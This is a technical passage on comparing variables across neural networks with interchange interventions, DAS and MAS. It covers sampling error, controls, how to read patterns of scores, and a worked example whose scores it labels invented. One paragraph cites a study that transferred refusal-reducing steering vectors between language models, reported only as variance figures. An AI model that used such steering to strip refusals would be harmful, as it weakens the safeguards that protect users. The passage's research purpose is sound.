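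The experimenter matches the rank by comparing a swap of $k$ coordinates with a whole-state map of rank $k$. For scaled orthogonal maps, this also matches the number of degrees of freedom. When Wang and colleagues compare two subspaces of different sizes, they cut the larger down to the size of the smaller.

To hold out combinations, the fitting data might include a Count of 12 only during demonstrations, while the test data includes it during responses. This is stricter than holding out random sequences, because every combination in a random test set may already appear in the training set. The choice of test set can matter a lot. Marincat's rotations worked almost perfectly on the numbers used for fitting but mostly failed on new ones.

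Even without a control, an experimenter can often work out what a trivial solution would score. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that, in their celebrity-face task, always guessing the more common value of each attribute gives 80.5 percent accuracy. This is 87.6 percent of the intact target's accuracy, so a hybrid that reaches 90 percent of the target's accuracy is only slightly better than guessing this way.

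### Sampling error and seeds

If a method succeeds on 90 percent of 1,000 independent test interventions, the standard error of its IIA is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92. Using 10,000 interventions would reduce the standard error to 0.003, but that error reflects only the precision of the measurement for one alignment between one pair of networks.

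Variation between networks can be much larger. Sudakov and colleagues transferred steering vectors that reduce refusals from Llama-3.2-1B to several other models, repeating each transfer with different seeds. One method's success rate had a standard deviation across seeds of 1.1 percentage points for one target model and 15.1 for another. If the IIA on counting had a standard deviation of 0.08 between pairs of networks, the average over five independent pairs would have a standard error of 0.036, almost four times the sampling error above.

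The published comparison is limited to one pair of separately trained Same-Object GRUs, because Grant trained two networks for each version of a task. More test interventions on that pair can't show whether another pair would behave the same way.

Restarting the alignment from new starting matrices on the same two networks is a search for the best solution, so it makes sense to choose the best run on validation data and test it once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* did this with three seeds. When the experimenter repeats the comparison on new networks, they should report every result, because selecting the best pair would hide the variation that the repetition is supposed to measure.

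When two methods use the same interventions, comparing them trial by trial gives a more precise estimate of their difference. Suppose the map scores 0.90 and MAS scores 0.87, with 40 trials where only the map succeeds and 10 where only MAS does. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.007. Treating the scores as independent would double it to about 0.014.

### Reading the pattern of scores

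| Pattern | Reading it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods succeed | The networks may share the variable | New combinations of values, and a comparison of swapped states with natural ones |
| Only the map succeeds | The source has the information in linear form, but a shared variable is unconfirmed | DAS within each network, then a larger $k$ and an invertible matrix |
| Both fail | No conclusion yet | A map from each network to itself, more restarts, other layers |
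| Swaps work in only one direction | One network can use the other's value, but the reverse fails | DAS within each network, and a separate map for the failed direction |
| Activations fit well but behaviour fails | The fit misses something that affects the output | Behavioural training that starts from the fitted map |

When both methods succeed, the swapped subspace might still contain more than one variable. Geiger and colleagues check whether the subspace found for a variable splits into parts that encode the inputs the program computes it from. For Count, these parts could be separate tallies of demonstrations and responses. High scores can also come from silent directions, so the table lists comparing swapped states with natural ones as a suggested check.

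If swaps work in only one direction, a separate map for the failing direction helps narrow down the cause. If that map succeeds, the sending network has the necessary information, and the problem is probably that the same rotation has to both read from a network and write to it. If the map fails even after several restarts, the information may be missing or stored in a form that a matrix can't use.

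Two networks can have similar activations without behaviour transferring between them. For two of Grant's separately trained transformers, CKA for the hidden states was 0.96, but MAS reached an IIA of only 0.087, about the score expected if the swaps had no effect. Steering can also transfer when the mapped vector is not similar to the target model's own. In two of Sadeghi and Becker's transfers into Gemma, the mapped steering vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet each had about 70 percent of the steering effect.

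Here are invented scores for two GRUs, with A as the source and B as the target. Runs 4 to 6 swap 64 coordinates.

| Run | A into B | Lowest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrestricted map, fitted to activations | 0.71 | not applicable |
| 2. Unrestricted map, trained on behaviour | 0.97 | not applicable |
| 3. Scaled orthogonal map | 0.96 | not applicable |
| 4. One-way swap | 0.95 | 0.12 (A into A) |
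| 5. Swaps both ways between A and B | 0.88 | 0.33 (B into A) |
| 6. MAS | 0.81 | 0.36 (A into A) |

Behavioural training raises the score from 0.71 to 0.97, so the activation fit leaves out something that B's behaviour depends on. Restricting the matrix and then the portion replaced lowers the score by only about 0.01 each time, so neither restriction explains the low MAS score. The one-way swap works when it reads Count from A and writes it to B, but fails when it writes to A. Training the other directions improves writing to A only a little.

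This matches the pattern in which only the map succeeds, so the next test is DAS within each network. Suppose it gives 0.38 in A and 0.96 in B. The problem is then inside A, and a better match between the networks wouldn't solve it. Suppose also that raising $k$ to 96 gives 0.40 in A, replacing the rotation with a general invertible matrix gives 0.41, and ten restarts of DAS all stay below 0.40. The failure is then unlikely to come from too small a subspace, non-orthogonal directions or unlucky training runs.

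The controls also support the map's result. The behaviour-trained map's score falls to 0.09 with shuffled pairs and 0.22 with an untrained source, but stays at 0.93 on held-out quantities. On four more pairs of networks, the map scores 0.94 to 0.98 and the lowest direction of MAS scores 0.31 to 0.42. The best reading is that A's hidden state contains Count in a form that B can use, but no linear swap has found a Count that A itself uses.

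If the DAS score in A had been 0.95 instead, both networks would have a swappable Count, and the low MAS score would point to a problem in matching them. The next step would be to start MAS from the two DAS rotations and allow a separate scale for each swapped direction.
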